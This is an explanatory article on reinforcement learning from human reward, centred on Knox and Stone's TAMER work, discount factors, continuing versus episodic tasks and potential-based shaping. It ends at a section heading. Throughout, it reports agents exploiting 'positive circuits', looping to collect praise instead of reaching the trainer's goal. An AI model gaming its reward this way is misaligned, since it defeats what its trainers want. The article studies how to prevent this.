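# Learning from human evaluations: how the choice of learning objective shapes what an agent does

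## The agent's objective and the trainer's goal

Learning from human evaluations is a family of machine-learning methods in which a person (the trainer) teaches a program (the agent) by judging its behaviour. The trainer presses a key for good or bad, gives a rating, or picks the better of two attempts, and the agent changes what it does in response. The approach suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can describe in code. The engineer who designs the agent must decide what quantity, computed from those judgements, the agent should try to maximize.

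The choice of objective matters even in a simple task. Suppose a woman wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards every step that brings it closer and gives nothing for any other step. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) uses this example and points out that a robot built to maximise the sum of future reward will, in some settings, typically do badly at what she wants. For instance, the robot might start five steps away in a corridor, with each reward counting as 1 and the session ending when it arrives. Walking straight to her earns 5. Stepping forward and back earns 1 for every two steps, and the robot can keep that up indefinitely, so after twelve steps its total is 6 and still growing. A robot that maximises total reward therefore learns to pace back and forth in front of her, although each of her rewards was sensible and the robot did what its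 designer built it to do.

### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents act step by step and receive numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state s (the robot's position in the corridor) and takes an action a (a step forward or back). A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking that action in that state. A policy is a rule, such as "always step forward" or "pace back and forth", that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

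To compare policies the agent needs a single number for a whole future of rewards. That number is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The first term, r₀, is the reward for the present action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step it lies in the future. When γ = 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as one now. When γ = 0, only r₀ counts, and the agent is fully myopic.

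Actions can have chance outcomes, so in practice agents work with expected returns, which are stored in a value function. V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An agent that has the Q function of the best policy can act well by picking the action with the highest Q in each state.

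Back in the corridor, suppose the robot stands one step from the woman. Stepping forward has a return of 1, and then the session is over. Pacing brings rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with a return of γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.5 this comes to about 0.67, less than 1, and the robot walks up to her. At γ = 0.9 it comes to about 4.7, and the robot paces. The trainer, her rewards and the corridor are the same in both cases. (Knox and Stone's name for a repeatable loop that earns more positive than negative reward is a positive circuit.)

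The sum also depends on the session ending when the robot arrives. In an episodic task, reaching certain states ends the episode. The agent then starts a new one, and no reward in it counts towards anything the agent did before. A continuing task has no such end, so later reward counts towards all earlier behaviour, weighted by the discount factor. Whether a task is episodic or continuing depends partly on the task itself and partly on the designer, who can program the agent to treat arrival at the goal as one more move that takes it back to the start.

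### From key presses to actions

In most reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function in advance. When a person teaches the agent, the rewards arrive in real time but with a delay, and only for behaviour the person happened to see, so the agent has to build a reward function from them. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced a framework for this called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). Trainers watched a simulation on a screen and pressed one key to give a positive signal and another to give a negative one. Nine people taught an agent to play Tetris, and nineteen taught one to solve mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to gather speed.

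The agent must first work out which action the trainer was evaluating with each key press. In mountain car, the agent chose a new action roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge actions one at a time, and each action was over before the trainer could respond to it. TAMER therefore divides each signal among recent steps, in proportion to the probability that each step was the target. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed a delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, since nobody reacts that fast. The step before it gets a quarter of the credit, and the two before that get three-eighths each.

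Next the agent fits a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the signal that the trainer would give for action a in state s. In the 2009 version, the model was a weighted sum of features of the situation. After each press, the program compared the signal with the model's prediction for the credited steps and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Because the model uses features, it can also predict the signal in situations that the trainer has never judged. When the trainer pressed nothing, the program did not update the model, because the trainer might just have looked away, or have stopped because the agent was already good enough.

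The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, the trainer reacts, and the cycle repeats. Knox and Stone found that they did not need to add random exploration. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted reward falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead.

The Tetris agents learned quickly, clearing about 66 lines on average by their third game. The best of the other learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared about 5 by that point. Some of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

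TAMER is simple because its agent chooses actions by their immediate reward alone. Setting γ to 0 in the formula for the return removes every term after r₀, leaving Q(s, a) = R(s, a). The reward model is therefore also an action-value function. Ranking actions by predicted reward is the same as ranking them by return, so the agent needs no transition function or planning. It needs only supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples. The fit need not be accurate in absolute terms. Knox and Stone note that if the model ranks the actions in each state correctly, an agent that follows it will behave just as it would with the trainer's true reward function.

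They also had a reason to think that γ = 0 suits human teachers. A programmed reward often comes only at the end of a task, and the agent must figure out which of many earlier actions earned it. An attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before pressing the key, so each key press is a direct judgment of what the agent has just done. If so, adding up future judgments would be unnecessary. But the trainer then has to judge nearly everything the agent does, because a fully myopic agent can learn which actions the trainer likes but not what goal they serve.

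With γ above 0 the reward model alone no longer settles the choice, since an action with a poor immediate reward may lead somewhere better. The agent must also estimate the value of the states that follow. One standard method, value iteration, does this by applying the same update to every state over and over:

V(s) ← the maximum over actions a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Knox and Stone built an algorithm of this kind, VI-TAMER, which keeps TAMER's credit assignment and reward model and replaces its choice rule with value iteration. The designer can then set γ to any value and leave the rest of the teaching loop as it is.

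TAMER is one of several designs. Some other methods treat a key press as evidence about which action is correct rather than as reward to collect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train language models, usually fits its reward model to comparisons between pieces of behaviour. Designers of these methods also have to decide what the agent should optimise.

### Two levels of performance

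The task objective is what the trainer wants done. The trainer ultimately judges the result by it, but the agent has no access to it. The learning objective is the quantity, computed from the trainer's evaluations, that the designer makes the agent maximise. Knox and Stone therefore distinguish two levels of performance: how well the agent maximises its learning objective, and how well the agent and its objective together accomplish the task. The pacing robot maximises its learning objective perfectly but fails completely at the task.

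The 2009 experiments already separated the agent's objective from the trainer's goal. The Tetris agents maximised predicted key presses, while the experimenters scored them by lines cleared, which played no part in the agents' learning.

It turns the choice of objective into a design problem that one can write down. Let L stand for a learning objective, meaning a discount factor together with a decision to treat the task as episodic or continuing. Let Ĥ_L be the reward model fitted to the signals that people give while they teach an agent with that objective, let π_L be the policy that maximises L under that model, and let J(π) be how well a policy does the trainer's task. The designer's problem is then:

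choose L so that J(π_L), averaged over trainers, is as high as possible.

Knox and Stone give a strict and a looser requirement for the learning objective. The strict requirement is that the policy that is best for the objective should also be best for the task. The looser requirement, the one that matters in practice, is that algorithms that do well on the objective should also do well on the task.

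Ĥ_L has a subscript because people adapt to the agent they are training. The woman in the corridor would presumably notice the pacing and start to punish steps away from her. If she gives −1 for each backward step, the loop's total reward is zero and walking to her is the better policy again. Knox and Stone accept that trainers adjust and can follow instructions, but they think designers should choose a discount factor that fits the rewards people give naturally, rather than rely on better instructions for trainers. They also raise the possibility that some appealing algorithms will not work with human trainers even after instruction and practice.

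There was already some evidence that trainers do not always use feedback as instructed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake, and told them that their messages were feedback. Fifteen of the 18 nevertheless rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot what to pick up next. The learning algorithm could not interpret hints about the future, so it treated these signals as ordinary reward for the present state.

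A mismatch between the two objectives is easy to confuse with noisy evaluations. Trainers press the wrong key, react late and change their minds, which introduces errors into the reward model. More data usually helps correct these errors, but it would not help the pacing robot, because its trainer was perfectly consistent. Further training would only reinforce the model's predictions that steps forward earn 1 and steps back earn 0.

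Knox and Stone took reward models fitted to the signals of the 19 mountain-car trainers, froze them, and trained new agents on each model at fifteen discount factors from 0 to 1, so each model's errors were the same at every setting. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, with the car still short of the hilltop when time ran out, yet on every model the agent collected more predicted reward per episode than at γ = 0. Noise alone cannot explain this. A bias in favour of low discount factors might explain part of it, because the trainers had originally been teaching a myopic agent and had probably fitted their signals to it. Knox and Stone therefore also ran live experiments, in which people taught an agent at the same discount factor the experimenters then used to judge it.

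The other explanation to rule out is weak optimisation, in which an agent fails at a task because it has not found the policy that its objective favours. The remedy would be a better algorithm or more computing, but a stronger optimiser would only make the corridor robot discover pacing sooner. The frozen-model agents at γ = 1 were not short of reward either. In the live experiments, VI-TAMER largely ruled out weak optimisation. The task was a grid of 30 squares, small enough for the program to update the value of every square about 40 times between moves, so the agent's behaviour trailed the best policy for the current reward model by a few steps at most. If two groups of such agents perform differently, the likely cause is the objective.

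### Discount factors in the early systems

When programmers write the reward function themselves, they rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone gathered the values used in earlier work with human trainers and found that most were much lower. TAMER used 0. Cobot, a software agent that chatted with users of the text-based online world LambdaMOO, used 0.7. The cake-baking robot and another robot study used 0.75, and two other projects used 0.9, including one in which people trained a robot by voice. At 0.7, the weight of a reward halves about every two steps. At 0.75, a reward ten actions ahead keeps less than 6% of its weight.

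TAMER's discount factor was backed by an argument, but the other projects seem to have discounted heavily without much comment. Thomaz and colleagues list 0.75 among their algorithm's settings without giving a reason, and Knox and Stone had to write to the researchers to learn the values for three of the publications. They say nobody had previously pointed out this pattern of heavy discounting or tested whether it was necessary.

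The system in *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* is only an apparent exception, because its high discount factor applied to very short time steps. Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues had a person train the controller of a simulated artificial arm with positive and negative key presses, and they set γ to 0.99. The controller chose a new action for every 5 milliseconds of recorded muscle signals, so one second was 200 steps. Since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.134, a reward one second ahead kept roughly 13% of its weight, as it would for an agent that acted once a second with a γ of about 0.13. In Knox and Stone's grid, where a step took 800 milliseconds, a γ of 0.99 leaves a reward one second ahead with almost 99% of its weight.

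## How far ahead the agent looks, and loops of positive reward

Most of the early systems discounted the future heavily, and few of their designers explained why. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, the conference paper that preceded their 2014 article, Knox and Stone argued that these designers had avoided what they call the positive circuits problem, perhaps without noticing it. People who teach by reward give more praise than blame, so some repeatable loop of behaviour will probably earn more praise than blame each time round. In an episodic task, reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward, so an agent that looks far enough ahead does better by staying in the loop.

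### How much people praise

In the cake-baking study by Thomaz and colleagues, an average of 69.8% of the rewards people gave were positive. Most participants (16 of 18, according to Knox and Stone) already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly. This counts against the explanation Thomaz and colleagues first gave, that people praised the robot more as it improved.

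Knox and Stone then added up the positive and negative reward each trainer gave in two sets of TAMER sessions, one with 27 people teaching Tetris and the other with the 19 mountain-car trainers. The positive total was larger for 45 of the 46 trainers and equal to the negative total for the other, a mountain-car trainer. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward than negative, though many of those agents averaged less than one line.

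Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat the robot as a social creature that needs encouragement, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. People may also give up on punishment because it seems to have no effect. The cake robot did not visibly react to a negative reward, so a trainer could easily conclude that it was ignoring them. The TAMER data are somewhat at odds with this second explanation, because almost all TAMER trainers favoured positive reward even though punishment can change a TAMER agent's behaviour within seconds.

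All of these people were teaching short-sighted agents, so the figures leave open how people would reward an agent that looks further ahead.

### Why the loop pays

Knox and Stone define a behavioural circuit as any repeatable behaviour that brings the agent back to where it started, such as walking in a circle or pushing against a wall without moving. Nearly every navigation task has many of these circuits. If most reward is positive, at least one circuit will probably give the agent more positive reward than negative, which makes it a positive circuit.

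At γ = 1, an agent that forever repeats a loop with positive total reward has an infinite return. A path to the goal has a finite return, however much the trainer rewards the arrival, because the episode ends there. The policy with the highest return therefore never reaches the goal.

Below γ = 1 both returns are finite and the outcome depends on the numbers. In the corridor, suppose that the woman now punishes retreats as well as rewarding approaches, so that a step towards her earns 1 and a step away costs p. The robot is one step from her. If it finishes, it gets 1. If it steps back and forward forever, its return is

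−p + γ − γ²p + γ³ − … = (γ − p)/(1 − γ²)

Looping is better when this is greater than 1, which simplifies to

γ² + γ > 1 + p

If she never punishes (p = 0), the robot will not finish once γ is above about 0.62. If the punishment for a step away is half the size of the reward for a step forward (p = 0.5), the limit rises to about 0.82. If the two are equal in size (p = 1), no discount factor below 1 makes the loop worthwhile. The table gives the same calculation for the five discount factors that Knox and Stone later tested with live trainers.

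| Discount factor | Return from looping if p = 0 | Penalty p needed to make finishing at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 0.97 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 |

A trainer who prefers not to punish could give a larger reward for the final step. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0, that reward would have to be about 50. Knox and Stone reach the same figure for any circuit that averages a reward of 0.5 per step. In their grid-world program, each key press counted as 1, and the program credited it to what the agent had been doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. To give the final step a reward of 50, a trainer would need to press the key about fifty times in roughly a second.

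A designer could also give the agent a small penalty for every step. The cake-baking program did this, according to an earlier account of the study, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005). Every state other than the goal had a built-in reward of −0.04, meant to encourage efficient routes. But one message from a participant could be worth as much as 1, enough to offset the penalty for 25 steps, so the penalty could hardly have outweighed steady praise. Still, 17 of the 18 participants taught the robot to bake the cake. Teaching with a positive bias can therefore succeed in an episodic task, at least when the discount factor is 0.75 and the robot learns slowly and may never discover the best loop.

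Knox and Stone doubt that it is enough for trainers to respond when they see a robot pacing, because they would have to make sure that no circuit anywhere in the task has a positive total reward, which may be a very unnatural way to teach. A good planning algorithm will find such a circuit even if there is only one.

The argument applies to tasks that end in success, but a game of Tetris ends when the player loses. A far-sighted agent that expects mostly praise would therefore try to keep the game going, as its trainer wants. Knox and Stone still suspected that γ = 0 would work best in most episodic tasks, including those without a goal. They based this guess on TAMER's successes in Tetris, in balancing a pole on a cart and in a simplified form of robot soccer.

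### Mountain car with stored feedback

Knox and Stone first tested the idea in their sweep of the 19 stored mountain-car models. Each new agent learned for 4,000 episodes. An episode ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps. The agent's score was its average over the last 500 episodes.

All 19 models led to the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 of them still did at γ = 0.99. On average, as the discount factor rose, the agents performed worse but collected more predicted human reward. For 16 of the models, every discount factor that led to the worst score also brought in more predicted reward than any discount factor that led to a better score. The other three broke this pattern by 15% or less.

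The agents at γ = 1 performed well at first, for a period that varied from model to model, and then their performance dropped quickly to the minimum. An experimenter who had stopped early would have reported a success. With more practice, the agents found behavior that brought more reward than reaching the hilltop. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each one repeated roughly the same circuit of states until time ran out. The evidence for loops in the other 14 models is indirect.

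The learning algorithm was approximate, so its weaknesses might have affected the scores. Knox and Stone argue that this does not matter at the two extremes of γ. At γ = 0, the agent follows the reward model. At γ = 1, any endlessly repeatable sequence with positive net reward is among the policies with the highest possible return, so an agent that has found one has not made a mistake. They concede that between these extremes another algorithm might have collected more reward, which makes the shape of the curve there less certain.

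A more serious limitation is that these 19 people had been teaching a myopic agent. When a new agent began to circle, nobody was there to punish it, and the model kept predicting the old rewards.

The trainers in the original sessions also had no reason to control the overall level of their rewards, because they were teaching an agent with γ = 0, which only compares the actions available in its present state. Rewards of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one teach it the same policy as 1 and −1, or 11 and 10. For a far-sighted agent in an episodic task, these three schemes are very different, since the first and third reward it for going in circles. In the sweep, the trainers' rewards were therefore judged by a standard that did not apply when they were teaching.

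Trainers do adjust when they can. In a study by Thomaz and colleagues, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected people to tire and give less feedback. In interviews, participants said they gave more once they realised their feedback was helping. The interface also let people attach a reward to a particular object, but the learning algorithm ignored which object they chose. Many participants tried this, noticed that it made no difference, and stopped.

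Stored feedback does let an experimenter change the discount factor γ alone and observe reward rising as performance falls, which is an advantage over live teaching, where the trainers and their rewards also differ between discount factors.

### Live teaching in a grid world

For the live test, Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each one to an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They recruited ten people per group and dropped some because of user errors, faulty logs or too little feedback, which left 42 trainers in groups of 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7.

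The trainers watched a simulated robot move through the grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route from start to goal took 19 moves. Their instructions were to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible" with reward and punishment, in whatever way they chose. After a practice session, the real session lasted until the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps (about four minutes). The agent was VI-TAMER, so poor planning is unlikely to explain a poor result.

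Success fell as the discount factor γ rose. Knox and Stone compared how many agents in each group reached the goal all five times. The groups are small enough to work out the counts from the p-values. All 10 agents succeeded at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 had a p-value of 0.0006, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about six times in ten thousand. The p-value was 0.0325 between 0 and 0.9. Between 0 and 0.7 it was 0.4444, which is no evidence of a difference.

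Trainers adapted in the direction that the corridor calculation would require. At γ = 0, all ten trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and at γ = 0.7, five of the eight did. At 0.99 and 1, most gave more negative reward than positive, which none of the earlier studies had found. One trainer in the 0.9 group wrote that the reward key got little response from the robot and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Overall, two-thirds of the 42 trainers still gave more positive reward than negative. The habit of praising is evidently strong but not fixed, and the earlier studies had measured it under conditions in which it did little harm.

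This adaptation was not enough to make the far-sighted agents succeed. People had only a few minutes to discover that an agent needs nearly as much blame as praise, and they might do better with more practice. Knox and Stone also warn that changing the instructions, the values of the keys or the algorithm could change the results qualitatively.

Most surprisingly, within each group, agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than agents that did. In every group, Knox and Stone found a threshold ratio that separated the complete failures from the rest, and this threshold fell as the discount factor rose.

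If trainers were simply reacting to performance, they should have punished the failing robots more. The positive circuits problem explains why the opposite happened. When a trainer praises every approach to the goal, the robot can earn more reward by backing away and approaching again, and more generous praise makes this loop more rewarding. When a trainer mostly punishes, nearly every step brings punishment, and the robot can end it only by reaching the goal. As the discount factor rises, the loop's future rewards count for more, so it takes less praise to keep the robot away from the goal.

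The balance of reward also became more negative as the discount factor γ rose, and this correlation was stronger among trainers whose robots reached the goal at least once (a rank correlation of −0.76, against −0.54 for all trainers). Knox and Stone suspect that a higher discount factor both pushes trainers towards punishment and causes those who praise heavily to fail, which leaves them out of the successful group.

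They then tested the explanation by checking each reward model for a loop with a positive total, which a program can do in a grid with 30 squares. Of the 42 models, 35 (83.3%) had one. The seven without one came from the groups with a discount factor (γ) above 0, so all ten trainers at γ = 0 had created such loops. Their robots still reached the goal every time, because an agent that ignores future reward gains nothing from a loop. An agent with γ = 1 would have done very badly with the same reward models.

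Half of the trainers who gave more negative reward than positive still had a positive circuit somewhere in their model, meaning a loop of behavior that earns net positive reward. The seven who avoided one all had a positive-to-negative ratio below 0.63. They gave at least about 1.6 units of negative reward for each unit of positive reward, which few people would choose to do when teaching.

The presence of a loop in nearly every model does not prove that each failing robot was following one, but together with the results on praise it makes the explanation a strong one. (Researchers who see feedback as a comment on the agent's policy would also expect loops when an agent adds the signals up as reward.)

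### The same problem in reward shaping

Programmers encountered positive circuits before anyone connected them with human trainers. In reward shaping, a programmer adds rewards to a task to guide the agent towards its goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a destination. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Their reward had the same flaw as the corridor with p = 0.

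Klassen illustrates the problem with a short track on which every move gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a programmer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives -1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the agent does better to repeat this indefinitely than to reach the goal and collect the 100.

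Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be higher for states nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it returns. In Klassen's example, a move back would cancel the extra 3 earned by a move forward, so the two moves would give a total reward of −2, as they did before the programmer added anything.

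The proof is short. Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. When one adds up the extra rewards, each discounted by its place in the sequence, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy. The first term approaches 0 if γ is below 1 and the agent loops forever, and it is 0 if the agent reaches a final state whose potential is 0. Looping and finishing therefore earn the same total from the extra rewards, and which is better depends only on the original rewards.

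For potential-based shaping to work in episodic tasks, the final state must have a potential of 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one exit from a state gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the exit with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. If both potentials are 0, it chooses the exit with the reward of 100.

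*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for a standard algorithm such as Q-learning, adding potential-based shaping rewards has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and starting the agent's estimate for every action in state s higher by Φ(s). The shaping in effect changes only the agent's first guess, which experience then corrects, whereas ordinary praise for progress permanently changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

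Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the best policy worse in some task unless the programmer knows more about how the task works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) finds that potential-based rewards remain the only safe additions even when the programmer knows certain things about how actions change the state.

A trainer's praise will satisfy this condition only by accident. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, the penalty for each step back has to equal the reward for a step forward, as in the corridor with p = 1. If the potentials are positive and rise towards the goal, the last step has to take back the reward the agent gained on the way, so the trainer would have to punish the agent for reaching the goal.

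A designer also cannot solve the problem by converting a trainer's signals into potential-based rewards. Shaping assumes that the task already has a correct reward function, which the extra rewards must not disturb. When a person's signals are the only reward, there is no such underlying function. If γ is below 1 and every reward is a difference in potential, all policies have the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal to the loop.

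Knox and Stone also considered making all human reward negative, so that the agent could always avoid further loss by ending the episode. They rejected this because the designer would have to know in advance that every possible ending is a success. A robot that loses reward at every step would have as much reason to drive off a cliff as to reach the water, and the trainer would have no way to mark the cliff as the wrong ending. Another remedy was to credit the agent with positive reward forever after it reaches an end state, much as a person who finishes one job is free to earn from the next. They did not test this directly, but they did test a closely related version, in which the agent treats the task as continuing and can go on earning reward after it reaches the goal.

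## Treating the task as one that never ends

Knox and Stone turned their grid world into a continuing task by having the agent experience the step into the goal as a move to the start square, so that the reward it receives on the next trip also counts towards the trip it has just finished. The trainer sees the robot reappear at the start in both the episodic and continuing versions. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), which first reported the experiment, they suggest thinking of this as "tricking the agent" into experiencing an episodic task as a continuing one.

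The value-iteration formula changes only for a step into the goal. The agent used to calculate Ĥ(s, a) + γ × 0 for that step, because nothing followed the end of the episode. Now it calculates Ĥ(s, a) + γV(start), where V(start) is the return it expects from the start square. If the trainer mostly praises, V(start) is large, and reaching the goal leads to more praise.

### Why general praise stops mattering

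Suppose a trainer is generous and adds a constant c to every reward she would otherwise give. In a continuing task the agent collects this bonus at every step, forever, whatever it does. Every policy's return therefore rises by the same amount:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

The policies keep their ranking, so the best one is still the best. In an episodic task, a policy that finishes after N steps collects the bonus only N times, and its return rises by

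c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

When c is positive, this gain increases the longer the policy takes to finish. With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, a policy that finishes in five steps gains about 4.1, and one that never finishes gains 10. More generous rewards from the trainer therefore give the agent more incentive to stay away from the goal.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which adding a constant to every reward removes the point of the task. In its grid world, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If a programmer adds 1 to every reward, all the rewards become 0, and wandering forever is as good as going straight to the goal.

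Suppose the woman in the corridor still gives the robot 1 for each step towards her and 0 for each step away. When the robot reaches her, it now starts again from its original place, five steps away. Walking forward earns 1 at every step forever, for a return of 1/(1 − γ). No step earns more than 1, so no other behaviour can earn a higher return. The table compares the robot's options when it stands one step from her.

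| Discount factor | Pacing forever | Finishing, if the task then ends | Finishing, if the task then restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 49.7 | 1 | 100 |

The trainer no longer has to punish steps away from her. In the episodic version with γ = 0.99, she had to punish them almost as strongly as she praised steps toward her. The discount factor must still be below 1, because at γ = 1 walking and pacing both have infinite returns and the agent cannot rank them.

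The derivation assumes that praise is equally generous everywhere, which real praise may not be. In 2013 Knox and Stone wrote that positive reward "should not" cause the same problem in a continuing task, and in 2014 that it "may not". Suppose there is a doorway halfway along the corridor, and the woman is so pleased when the robot comes through it that she gives 3 for that step. A full trip now earns 7 in five steps, an average of 1.4 per step. Going back and forth through the doorway earns 3 every two steps, an average of 1.5, so a robot with γ = 0.99 stays at the doorway. The continuing formulation makes the trip to the goal a circuit with positive reward, but that circuit still has to earn more per step than any other. The remedy is much milder than before, because taking off slightly more than 0.2 for each step back through the doorway gives the full trip the higher average again.

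### Paying the agent to finish

The same arithmetic helps explain why Knox and Stone preferred this formulation to two other remedies. In an episodic task, making every reward negative amounts to adding a large negative constant, which makes the agent head for whichever ending is nearest.

The other remedy was a fixed reward for finishing, such as b at every imaginary step after the end, worth b/(1 − γ) in total. If b is smaller than the average reward from the best loop, a sufficiently far-sighted agent will still prefer the loop. If b is much larger than anything the trainer gives, the agent will rush to any ending that earns it, including a bad one. A suitable b depends on how generously the trainer praises, which the designer does not know in advance and which may change during the session.

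Knox and Stone point out that, if the agent's value estimates are accurate, the continuing version is equivalent to giving the agent a final reward equal to V(start), its own expected return from the start. This reward scales with the trainer's praise, so a trainer who praises twice as much doubles both the value of the loops and the final reward.

### Learning and planning at the same time

To test the continuing formulation, Knox and Stone again used VI-TAMER, which runs four processes in parallel:

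- The action process chooses a move about every 800 milliseconds. For each possible move, it adds the predicted reward to the discounted value of the next square, and it takes the move with the highest total.
- The interface process listens for key presses and divides each one among the recent steps that the trainer could have been judging.
- The modelling process waits until a step is too old to receive any more credit, then uses that step's total to adjust the reward model.
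- The planning process sweeps through all 30 squares every 20 milliseconds and recalculates their values from the latest reward model.

The program ran in the trainers' own web browsers, so Knox and Stone fixed the interval between sweeps to limit the effect of differences in computer speed. The program set the value of every square to zero only at the start of training, so each later sweep started from values that were nearly right for a slightly older reward model.

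Unlike the 2009 version of TAMER, this program updates the reward model after every step, even if the trainer has pressed nothing. The model therefore learns to predict a reward of 0 for moves that get no feedback. To a far-sighted agent in a continuing task, 0 is a poor reward if most steps earn praise, so a trainer can discourage a move by not praising it.

The 40 sweeps between moves leave some error in the values. At γ = 0.99, they are guaranteed to remove only about a third of the initial error, since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67. But the agent only needs to rank the actions correctly, and the ranking can settle much sooner than the values. Its behaviour can therefore still keep up with the reward model, which a fair comparison of objectives requires. At γ = 1 there is no such guarantee, and in a continuing task with mostly positive reward the values can keep growing for as long as the program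 runs.

### The continuing grid world

Knox and Stone recruited 25 people for each of the five discount factors they had used before (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1). After they removed unusable sessions, 107 trainers remained, in groups of 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23. The grid, instructions and keys were the same as in the episodic experiment. Training could now continue for up to ten trips or 450 steps, but for the comparison Knox and Stone counted only the first five trips within the first 300 steps.

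At γ = 0.99, 19 of the 23 agents reached the goal all five times, the highest rate of any group. At γ = 0.9, 14 of 20 did so, and at γ = 1, 12 of 23. In the episodic experiment, 5 of 10 had done so at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. No two groups in the continuing study differed significantly, though the difference between 0.99 and 1 came closest to significance (p = 0.0574). Knox and Stone describe the result at 0.99 as the first successful non-myopic learning from human reward, apart from the prosthesis controller with its 5-millisecond steps.

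With groups of about 20, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected, so the experiment does not show that all discount factors below 1 work equally well. At γ = 0 the agent ignores the future, which makes the episodic and continuing tasks identical, yet the success rate was lower than the perfect score in the earlier episodic experiment. The difference was not significant (p = 0.2890), and Knox and Stone attribute it to chance or to a weaker group of trainers. If the trainers were weaker, comparing the two experiments would understate the benefit of the continuing formulation at high discount factors. When Knox and Stone repeated the γ = 0.99 condition with 22 new trainers for a later experiment, the agents did slightly, but not significantly, better.

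In the continuing task, agents that received a more positive balance of reward tended to succeed more, whereas in the episodic task the agents that never reached the goal had received the most positive balance in their group. The rank correlation between reward balance and success in the continuing task was above 0.59 in each of the three groups with γ at 0.9 or below, and positive but not significant at 0.99 and 1. One would expect this if trainers simply praise good behaviour and the praise does no harm.

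Trainers also had less need to adapt to the discount factor, γ. Among trainers whose agents succeeded fully, the balance of reward was almost uncorrelated with γ when γ was below 1 (r = −0.06, p = 0.66). When Knox and Stone included the γ = 1 group, the correlation was −0.32 and statistically significant, so successful trainers at γ = 1 still tended to be harsher.

### Whether the agents had learned the goal

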